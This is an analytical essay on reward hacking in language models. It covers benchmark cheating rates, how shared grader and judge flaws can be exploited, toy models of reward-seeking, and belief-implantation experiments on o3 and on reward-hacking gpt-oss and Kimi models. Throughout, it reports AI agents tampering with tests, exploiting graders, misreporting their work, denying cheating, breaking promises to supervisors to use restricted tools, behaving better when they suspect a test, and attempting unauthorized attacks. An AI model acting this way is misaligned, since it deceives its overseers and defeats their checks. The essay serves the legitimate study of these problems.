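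In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. By December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) had covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

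That description matches Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched the same week. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker's reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent's behavior counts as reward hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

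| Model | Developer | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures compare developers at a single point in time, so they don't show whether hacking rates have fallen. Comparing them with the summer's results would be misleading because the tasks and definitions differ. The figures do show that high rates of hacking are not inevitable in capable models.

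Every model faced the same scenarios, so the quality of the benchmark's graders can't explain why the models' rates differ. The models with low rates may have had better graders in training, since a model that got no reward for exploits would have had less chance to learn to use them. They may also be more motivated to do the intended task, or better at recognizing a test of cheating and behaving well in it.

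An informal experiment suggests that at least one model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57 to 53 percent. If Fable 5.2 can also recognize such tests without being told, it could cheat much less in benchmarks than elsewhere. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

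Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate on Gray Swan's test, but on a wider benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus about 30 percent. Fable's attempts looked so honest that peralice at first thought the grader had flagged cheating by mistake. A closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers its solutions used, in ways that hid what the code was doing. Fable also exploited real flaws in the grader for a separate programming task. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 misreports its work and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

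OpenAI's low rates also need checking in other settings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier Astra model attempted unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 in simulated cybersecurity evaluations. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The GPT-6.2 version may behave better, but a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't show that it does so in cybersecurity work.

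Records of ordinary use give less reason to suspect that a model is performing for a test. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding conversations for false claims of success and for attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Both were common, and nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. False claims of success resemble the summary habit in the date-counting example, and a benchmark that checks only for test tampering would miss them.

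## When different grader errors favor one general policy

Grader errors are correlated when many graders or environments share a flaw, and idiosyncratic when each has its own. For example, a confident claim that the work is finished can lead many AI judges to accept unfinished work, whereas looking for a file of expected answers helps only where such a file exists. Both kinds of error can reward exploitation, but they differ in whether it helps to work out what a particular grader scores highly.

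### Shared flaws, readable flaws and hidden flaws

Suppose every grader adds 0.2 to the score of a flattering answer. A policy that always flatters gains 0.2 in every episode. A policy that tracks the grader would infer that each grader rewards flattery and gain the same 0.2, minus the reward it loses by making that inference. Training on this flaw therefore gives grader tracking no advantage over always flattering.

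Suppose half of the graders add 0.2 to long answers and subtract 0.2 from short ones, while the other half do the reverse. A model that always writes long answers gains 0.2 half the time and loses 0.2 the other half, so its average gain is zero. If the prompt contains a clue about which grader will score the answer, a model that uses the clue to choose the length gains 0.2 every time. Without a clue, no choice of length gains anything on average on a new question, though a model can still memorize which length scored well on a question it has already seen.

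The same comparison works for any set of flaws. Let w_k be the share of episodes scored by graders of type k, and g_k(a) the extra reward that those graders give to behavior a. Then

best single habit = max over a of Σ w_k g_k(a)

best response to each grader = Σ w_k [max over a of g_k(a)]

The difference between them is the most reward that knowing the grader can add. It is zero when the same trick works best on every grader, and 0.2 in the example with clues. If 90 percent of graders prefer long answers, always writing long answers earns 0.16, and knowing the grader adds 0.04. A policy that gives up 0.05 of reward to identify its grader would then do worse than one that always writes long answers, even though the graders differ.

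| Pattern of flaws | What collects the extra reward | Does modeling the grader pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | One habit, such as flattery | No, the habit earns as much with less effort |
| Different, with clues in the context | Adapting to each grader | Yes, if the gain exceeds the cost |
| Different, with no clues | Memorized answers to repeated questions | No |

Hiding the grader's identity doesn't always stop a model from learning to exploit grader errors. If one grader gives higher scores for confident wording, another for citations and a third for bullet points, an answer with all three features will score higher with any of them. Hiding the grader prevents this only if the graders' preferences conflict, as the preferences about length do, or if there are too many to satisfy at once.

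Inferring what a grader rewards can also take a lot of reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any interaction, especially one about reward, by reasoning at great length about the environment's real purpose. It considered what the developers would want it to think they wanted, and so on through several levels. Such reasoning can support nearly any interpretation, so it may use many tokens without identifying the grader.

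### How far AI judges share their flaws

If developers score most tasks with AI judges, the flaws may be largely the same everywhere. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made by giving five small open models two different prompts each. Each judge picked the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs, and the researchers measured how often the judges were wrong about the same pairs. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

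n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. A leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models share more errors, but it finds more overlap between models from the same developer.

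*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models also tend to be wrong in the same places as another kind of judge, called a decision model. The vendor of one decision model warns that it may read negation and scope literally. Language models told to pay attention to negation and scope still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. But the judges also tended to rate work lower than human raters did, and a policy can't gain extra reward from scores that are too low.

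These studies used fixed sets of answers, so they show that judges err on the same items, not that one trick would fool them all. They do make such tricks more likely, and averaging more judges would not remove them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error on an answer into a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. For the average of J judges,

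variance of the error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 4, the variance is 5 with one judge and 1.4 with ten, and it never falls below 1. Suppose a policy samples 1,000 answers and submits the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on how far the judges will overrate that answer, apart from any bias that applies to every answer. For normally distributed errors, the bound is 8.3 points with one judge, 4.4 with ten and 3.7 with unlimited judges.

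Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If all of them overrate an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify the shared error without further assumptions. As with the records of a single grader, a developer needs outside evidence of quality to detect a shared flaw, which a model can easily exploit through a habit.

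### A common flaw or a common way of finding flaws

These results might suggest that a model learns to track the grader only when grader errors are correlated. On this view, if each environment rewards a different trick, the effects on the model cancel out, as independent judges' errors do when averaged, and the model can learn something general only from a flaw that the graders share.

However, training in many environments differs from averaging many judges. A single answer has to please all the judges on a panel at once, but a policy can behave differently in each environment. It can learn to copy an answer file in one and write a confident summary in another. Learning one of these behaviors doesn't undo the other, although the two may remain separate habits rather than form one general policy.

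Training on a flaw that every grader shares teaches something that applies everywhere, but flattery that works on every grader is still a local exploit, because it doesn't require a model of the grader. Yudkowsky's argument about raters concerned errors that can be described compactly, and the more compactly an error can be described, the simpler the habit that can exploit it.

Grader-tracking gains an advantage when the flaws differ but the same method finds them. Suppose one coding environment leaves the expected answers in a file, another checks only the last line of the output, and a third uses a judge that accepts the agent's summary without checking it. No single trick works in all three, but an agent that first works out how its score is calculated could exploit each of them, provided that each contains some clue. An agent that finds one flaw is therefore more likely to find the others,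 even though the flaws themselves are uncorrelated.

A method that works in many environments may not involve modeling the grader. For example, an agent can search nearby folders for answers without any idea of who or what will score the result, and this works in any environment that leaves answers there.

*SocioHack*, a set of 72 simulated social systems, illustrates a broader method. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) based 32 of these systems on real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model read the rules and scoring criteria, then proposed a plan. Whenever it exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule that closed it, so repeating the exploit earned nothing. With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes, compared with 43 percent when the researchers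 gave it the growing list of closed loopholes but did not update its weights.

Reinforcement learning thus helped the model find a series of different flaws. But Liu and colleagues found that the model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. They take this as evidence that it was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. Finding gaps in rules is a general skill, and a model can have it without being good at predicting how its grader will score. The prompt also supplied the scoring criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would look for them if they weren't given.

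Evidence that hacking spreads is similarly ambiguous. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to override a checker in one environment hard-coded visible test results in another. The paper suggests that models generalize a disposition to exploit rewards, but the result would also fit a habit of trying to pass whatever check is visible.

### A worked comparison

How much variety grader-tracking needs depends on how often it succeeds and what it costs. Suppose each environment has its own flaw, worth 0.2 in extra reward. Local exploits collect the full 0.2 in familiar environments, where the policy has had enough practice to learn them, and nothing elsewhere. A grader-tracking policy finds the flaw 60 percent of the time in any environment, but the effort costs it 0.05 in every episode. Its average gain is

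0.6 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.07

Local exploits gain 0.2(1 − u) on average, where u is the share of episodes from unfamiliar environments. The grader-tracking policy gains more than this when u is above 0.65. The next table adds a combined policy, which uses local exploits where it has them and models the grader only in unfamiliar environments.

| Episodes from unfamiliar environments | Local exploits only | Grader-tracking only | Combined |
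|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.161 |
| 65% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.116 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

The combined policy does best in every row. Some grader-tracking can therefore increase reward well below the 65 percent threshold, but only as a fallback, and the fallback adds little when unfamiliar environments are rare. When they make up 30 percent of environments, it adds 0.021 to the reward from local exploits. A model trained under those conditions might show no sign of modeling its grader on familiar tasks but start modeling it on new ones.

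Environments also become familiar with practice. Suppose a local exploit takes 1,000 attempts to learn, and training includes 5.3 million attempts, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run did. For 65 percent of those attempts to come from unfamiliar environments, developers would need about 3,500 environments, each with its own flaw. Training for longer on the same environments lowers the share of unfamiliar attempts and so favors local exploits.

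With a more capable model, less variety in environments is enough to favor the general policy. If the policy found the flaw 90 percent of the time with the same overhead, its average gain would be 0.13, and it would beat local exploits once 35 percent of episodes came from unfamiliar environments. If it found the flaw less than 25 percent of the time, as is likely when the context gives no clues, it would do worse than a policy that never exploited anything.

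In the example, correlation between the flaws makes general grader-tracking less likely to win. Suppose 90 percent of episodes come from unfamiliar environments, but some of those share a flaw that the policy has already learned to exploit. Local exploits then work in those episodes too, and once about 28 percent of the unfamiliar episodes contain that flaw, local exploits match the grader-tracking policy's 0.07.

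Replacing one judge with many different judges can reduce the reward for a habit such as flattery. But if the policy can tell from the prompt which judge is in use, it also gains more from modeling the judge. Having several judges score each attempt together avoids some of this problem because the policy faces the same panel every time.

### The "Physics of RL" model

The worked comparison treats the policies as finished, but a model has to learn them, and the order in which it learns matters. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model of training, asks when reasoning about reward will come to dominate. It sorts attempts into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. In one environment, the expected reward is

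R = zS + (1 − z)L

Here z is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking reasoning. S is the reward-seeking skill, meaning the average reward of those attempts, and L is the local skill, the average reward of the rest. Local skill includes honest ability as well as local exploits. The model gives z, S and L each an underlying log-odds value, which keeps them between 0 and 1. If training follows the gradient of R, these log-odds change at the following rates:

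log-odds of z: z(1 − z)(S − L)

log-odds of S: a × z × S(1 − S)

log-odds of L: b × (1 − z) × L(1 − L)

The constants a and b are learnabilities, which set how quickly each skill improves with practice. In the first equation, reward-seeking reasoning becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two, the model gets better at whichever skill it practices.

If reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare, nearly all of the practice goes to local skill, which may catch up before the reasoning has spread. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with higher skill and local skill improves slowly, or if both start at the same level and reward-seeking improves quickly enough to pull ahead.

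When a model trains in many environments, transfer between them also matters. An update in one environment can make the model reason about reward more often in others, and a skill practiced in one can improve performance elsewhere. If there are N similar environments and a fraction c of an update's effect carries over to each of the others, the update's total effect is 1 + (N − 1)c times its effect in that environment alone. With 1,000 environments and c = 0.1, the total effect is about 100 times as large.

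A rough calculation shows how this can favor reward-seeking. Suppose S starts at 0.6 and L at 0.3, b = 1, reward-seeking reasoning transfers completely, and neither skill transfers. The table gives the approximate number of environments needed for reward-seeking reasoning to appear in half of all attempts before local skill catches up.

| Starting share of reward-seeking attempts | Environments needed |
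|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting share requires about ten times as many environments. On logarithmic axes, the boundary is nearly a straight line, which is the scaling law *Physics of RL* reports. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more environments doesn't change the calculation, because each local skill then gets less practice.

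The essay also simulates up to 10,000 environments that vary in difficulty and in similarity to each other. More diversity still leads to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. Whether it does depends on the pattern of flaws. When graders share a flaw, the habit that exploits it also transfers well and soon scores as well as reward-seeking. When flaws differ but leave clues, reward-seeking has the advantage in skill, and competing habits transfer poorly. When flaws are hidden, reward-seeking has no advantage, so diversity alone won't make it spread.

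### Objections to the model

One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that its model leaves out the difficulty of learning a skill. If one way of reasoning about reward can replace thousands of local skills, accounting for that difficulty should favor it even more strongly than the model predicts. But reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since an agent that knows a grader rewards fast code still has to know how to write it. If reward-seeking adds little to that knowledge, training may improve the local skill instead.

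The essay assumes that practice without reward-seeking reasoning doesn't help attempts that involve it, and acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic. It suggests that if that practice did help, reward-seeking would be easier to reach, because the reasoning could build on everything the model had learned. The objection about cost implies the opposite effect, and only measurements of real training could show which effect is larger.

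One reader pointed out that other patterns besides reward-seeking transfer well. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. The model's central result would apply equally to careful planning, checking one's work, or a general habit of doing what the user asked. More diverse training favors general patterns that earn reward, and whether those include grader-tracking depends on how much the graders reward it.

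A different reader questioned the model's definition of reward-seeking. Suppose an AI system has to improve a user's health and its reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The essay's author replied that a reward-seeker could behave like a helpful coach here, because the model only distinguishes an AI that thinks about the grading process and optimizes for it from one that merely takes actions that score well. The reader objected that this conflates using foresight with treating the reward process as something to manipulate. An AI that plans to seize control of its reward signal does both, while one that plans to force the user to exercise only uses foresight. Training could also produce either behavior without any foresight, by reinforcing small accidental successes.

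*Physics of RL* does not claim to describe real training in detail. It proposes testing its equations on small language models in which researchers can set the starting share of reward-seeking and measure transfer directly. The model identifies what to measure, but its predicted numbers of environments mean little until someone runs these tests.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* removes the diversity by analyzing a single task on which two patterns of reasoning earn the same reward. A head start decides the outcome, as in the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues, but luck also matters when each update uses only a few attempts. Two patterns that start out equally likely can end up with very different probabilities, because whichever one the model happens to try more often in the first few steps gains a lead. Training runs with the same starting model and the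 same graders could therefore produce different motivations. Geodesic leaves open how far this holds with many tasks.

### Kludges of motivations

The alternative to one general policy is the kludge of narrower motivations that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. These motivations can be narrow in two ways. An agent might always want to pass incorrect tests, but this would affect its behavior only when a task contains one. It might also have a motivation only in certain settings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model studied at Anthropic that hacked its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

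The main reason to doubt that training will produce a kludge of narrow habits is that such a kludge does badly in new environments. When a model has no habit suited to a new environment but can tell what would score well, a successful attempt has to rely on a more general motivation, which the update then strengthens. This happens repeatedly as training introduces more environments, while training reinforces each narrow habit only in its own setting. Redwood Research gives the same reason for expecting one simple goal that applies everywhere, though it considers this outcome far from certain.

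Mallen and Shlegeris compare this process to how language models learn from text. Training on a passage strengthens both the model's memory of that passage and general rules about language that help with many other passages. The general rules get more reinforcement overall, and they make up much of what a large model knows. A commenter replied that models do memorize some passages word for word, and that larger models seem to memorize a greater share of their training text. Larger models might likewise have room for more special-purpose habits alongside their general ones.

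There is also reason to expect kludges, because developers may use thousands of tasks but only a handful of kinds of grader, such as a reward model and a set of test suites. A model with one motivation for each kind of grader could then earn nearly all of the available reward. The worked comparison therefore depends on the number of distinct flaws rather than the number of tasks, so a thousand coding problems with the same weak checker count the same as one.

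Habits can also be faster than reasoning about the grader, but a model that uses them could still have a general motivation. Like the combined policy, it could normally rely on habits and fall back on tracking the grader when they fail. This makes the two hypotheses hard to tell apart on familiar tasks.

The distinction affects how dangerous the model may be. Redwood Research classes a fixed habit, such as hard-coding the answer that a wrong test expects, as reward hacking but not fitness-seeking. It suspects that models with only such habits are less dangerous, because they are less ambitious and may behave incoherently outside the usual circumstances. But some kludges could include dangerous goals, and Mallen and Shlegeris warn that a model's behavior after deployment depends heavily on which motivations its kludge contains.

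### Goblins

A local exploit can spread far, as it did when OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality encouraged ChatGPT to mention goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and by then the cause was easier to find. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

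OpenAI then compared pairs of training outputs for the same task, one with a creature and one without. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favor the output with the creature in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

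Reusing the model's answers as training examples could then spread the habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to discourage such mentions.

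The flaw was in one reward signal, but the behavior appeared where that signal was absent. A model that was tracking the grader would have had a reason to mention goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, since that reward gave them nothing extra anywhere else. OpenAI's account contains no sign of such reasoning. The pattern looks more like a verbal habit that training strengthened in one setting and that then spread to others. How widely a behavior spreads is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is tracking its graders.

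## Experiments on whether exploitation generalizes to new graders

A habit can spread widely without relying on any beliefs about a grader, as the goblins did. To distinguish such a habit from a grader-tracking policy, researchers need situations in which the two lead to different behavior. They can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match, or they can test whether it exploits a grader flaw that training never rewarded it for exploiting.

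In the date-counting task, for example, the summary habit would persist even if the agent came to believe its judge rewarded admissions of failure, while a grader-tracking policy would start admitting failures. If the agent learned of another judge that overrates citations, only the grader-tracking policy would add them.

### Defining grader-tracking by its response to beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking, their name for grader-tracking, as the degree to which a model's behavior is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it would have acted differently if it had believed something else about the grader. This can vary between settings, so a model might track graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but follow simple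 rules about pleasing users in conversation.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this sensitivity. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved partway through training) reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in some transcripts, the model acted on a view of its grader without writing it down.

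Stating the grader's preference in the prompt creates a different problem, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model choosing between users and a grader picked users because it thought graders would reward that choice. In another, a model took the stated preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. A model that reasons this way can appear loyal to people while tracking the grader it thinks is really there.

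To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it. Another AI model writes thousands of news articles, memos, papers and other documents set in a world where a chosen claim is true. They then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents. One document is a script for a programming video, in which graders favor list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. Another is a training manual about fictional EU rules that require for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so the model has no example to imitate.

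Implanting one belief at a time did not work. In early trials, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an EU regulation that required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply and wrote list comprehensions. A model devoted to its users could similarly infer that they want whatever graders reward.

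The researchers therefore implant two opposing beliefs at once. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. In a second copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of outputs that have feature f, G is the grader and D is the opposing party, then

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight, so it measures the grader's influence relative to a rival's, not the grader's total influence.

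For most results, the researchers replace each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. This makes features comparable even if a model almost never uses some of them. An increase from 1 to 5 percent multiplies the odds by about five and gives a gap of 1.65, while an increase from 50 to 54 percent gives only 0.16.

The experiments use three neutral choices of Python style: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotes, and code that handles errors or code that stops when one occurs. The parties are OpenAI's grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which serves as a control because it should have little influence on a coding model. Each side of a conflict gets about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, so neither side has an advantage in quantity.

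### Checking the method on models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance which party an ordinary model favors, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to favor a particular one. They placed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in workspaces where users, graders and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, and told it which party to favor. They kept the attempts in which it complied and had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal. They then fine-tuned on these attempts to produce a separate model for each party.

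On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For instance, when the grader's preference for comprehensions conflicted with the users' preference, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favor. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method also identified the right party for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader.

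The researchers attribute this failure to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its target least reliably of the three. Training it to please users still moved the gap toward users on all four sets of tasks. A change in the gap from one related model to another is therefore more trustworthy than the gap's absolute size, which may also depend on how believable the documents about each party are.

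The three models in the check learned their targets from a modest number of examples, so they may have learned only surface patterns. A method that detects those patterns might not detect a preference built up by long training. Most results also come from a single fine-tuning run per setting. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, the final rates fell between 82 and 86 percent, but the samples overlapped heavily.

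### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned models from each checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions of each conflict, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets placed the coding inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but only the style of the code counted toward the gap.

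Averaged over the 14 sets, the gaps between the grader and users, leadership and EU law all grew in the grader's favor from the early to the late checkpoints. The estimated probability that the gap had grown was 1.000 in each case. Gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less.

The growth was clear on short Python problems, but on more realistic programming exercises the estimated probability of any growth was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on which party opposed the grader. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's standing relative to users had probably fallen.

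One alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint recalled the implanted beliefs more often. This would widen its grader gap even if its preference for graders stayed constant, while the gaps between other parties would stay near zero. Recall did increase. In the ten sets with ethical conflicts, among the attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned an implanted belief rose from about 1 to 11 percent.

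The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts whose reasoning recalled the beliefs correctly. The grader gap still grew against all three parties, with estimated probabilities of at least 0.997. But this restriction left no more than 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten sets, and only seven or eight of the 14 sets had enough data for a comparison. So the evidence against this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the gap grew.

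Another possibility is that graders are more closely associated with programming than users or executives are, so a more skilled programmer might think of them first. The researchers propose to test this with a conflict between the grader and Python's official style guide, but they have not yet done so.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A preference for one kind of loop is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one version of the new documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses the two preferences. The fine-tuned models were then given a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get the access rights, the models had to promise a supervisor that they would never use the tool, so they could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table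 shows how often they broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

Fine-tuning on either version of the documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking to well below its previous rate, perhaps because any discussion of honesty made the subject more salient. The late checkpoint became more honest only when the documents said that the grader wanted honesty. When they said that only the leadership wanted it, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it more deceptive.

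In one transcript, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped to report the problem. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

The documents described situations much like this task, so the result could have been specific to it. But the same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

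These results come from one training run of one model family, and safety training might have changed them. The researchers assume that fine-tuning on the documents changes only the intended beliefs, but they did not check this by comparing the original and fine-tuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts. They searched the models' reasoning for doubts about the implanted beliefs and found no clear cases, but they warn that future models may notice such beliefs and hide their true preferences. Most of the tasks were short, and models recalled the beliefs less reliably in complex settings, so the method may work worst on the long tasks where cheating would matter most.

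The o3 results show that sensitivity to the grader grew during reinforcement learning, but they also leave open whether grading errors caused the growth. The researchers did not vary the graders' accuracy during the run, so they cannot compare it with one that had better grading. Accurate graders might also make a model more sensitive to grading, because a unit test can clarify what a vague request requires.

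### Models trained to exploit their tests

The connection with exploitation is closer in two models that Redwood Research trained to reward-hack. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in this training, implanted the same beliefs as before, about graders, users, leadership and EU law, in both the reward-hacking models and the originals.

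On short Python problems, the researchers measured how much each model shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists, averaged over the three opposing parties. Reward-hacking training raised this average from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

This is the most direct evidence that training on an exploit can generalize beyond it. Redwood's training rewarded passing tests, which the models did by tampering with them, while the belief test measured how the models built lists. The implanted documents never mentioned tampering. If the models had learned only to edit test files, they would have had no reason to use comprehensions when they believed a grader liked them, and the gap would not have changed. The before-and-after comparison uses the same starting model and the same documents, so the source of the change is easier to identify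 than in the o3 run.

The difference between the two models fits this interpretation. Redwood had independently observed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly. On the other sets of tasks, the reward-hacking versions also generally had larger gaps than the originals, except for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task. The result for gpt-oss-120b is notable because its training relied on one shared flaw, which a local exploit should be enough to handle.

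But the comparison lacks an important control. The unmodified models had not gone through Redwood's coding training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exploiting tests from the effect of extra reinforcement learning with tests. Training a third version on the same tasks, with files it could not edit, would help separate them.

Implanting the beliefs may also have disturbed the behavior under study. Afterward, the reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b edited test files in only 2 percent of attempts, the same rate as the original model. It still cheated more than the original by writing code that treated the tested input specially. It passed an impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original.

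The belief test can also measure a model's sensitivity to a grader when the task offers no way to cheat, which is useful because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model can behave well without hacking.

### A model taught about its graders' errors

An earlier experiment at Anthropic gave a model the chance to exploit reward model flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues began by training Claude 3.5 Haiku on more than 520,000 synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which had found 52 errors in the reward models used across the AI industry. The supposed errors included giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, whatever the dish, and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor.

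The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They held out the other five and removed any example where one of them could have applied. One held-out error was a supposed preference for legal discussions that end by urging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime. Another was a preference for poems followed by extra rhymes about the task itself.

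The table shows how often the model exploited an error when an answer gave it the chance.

| Stage of training | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

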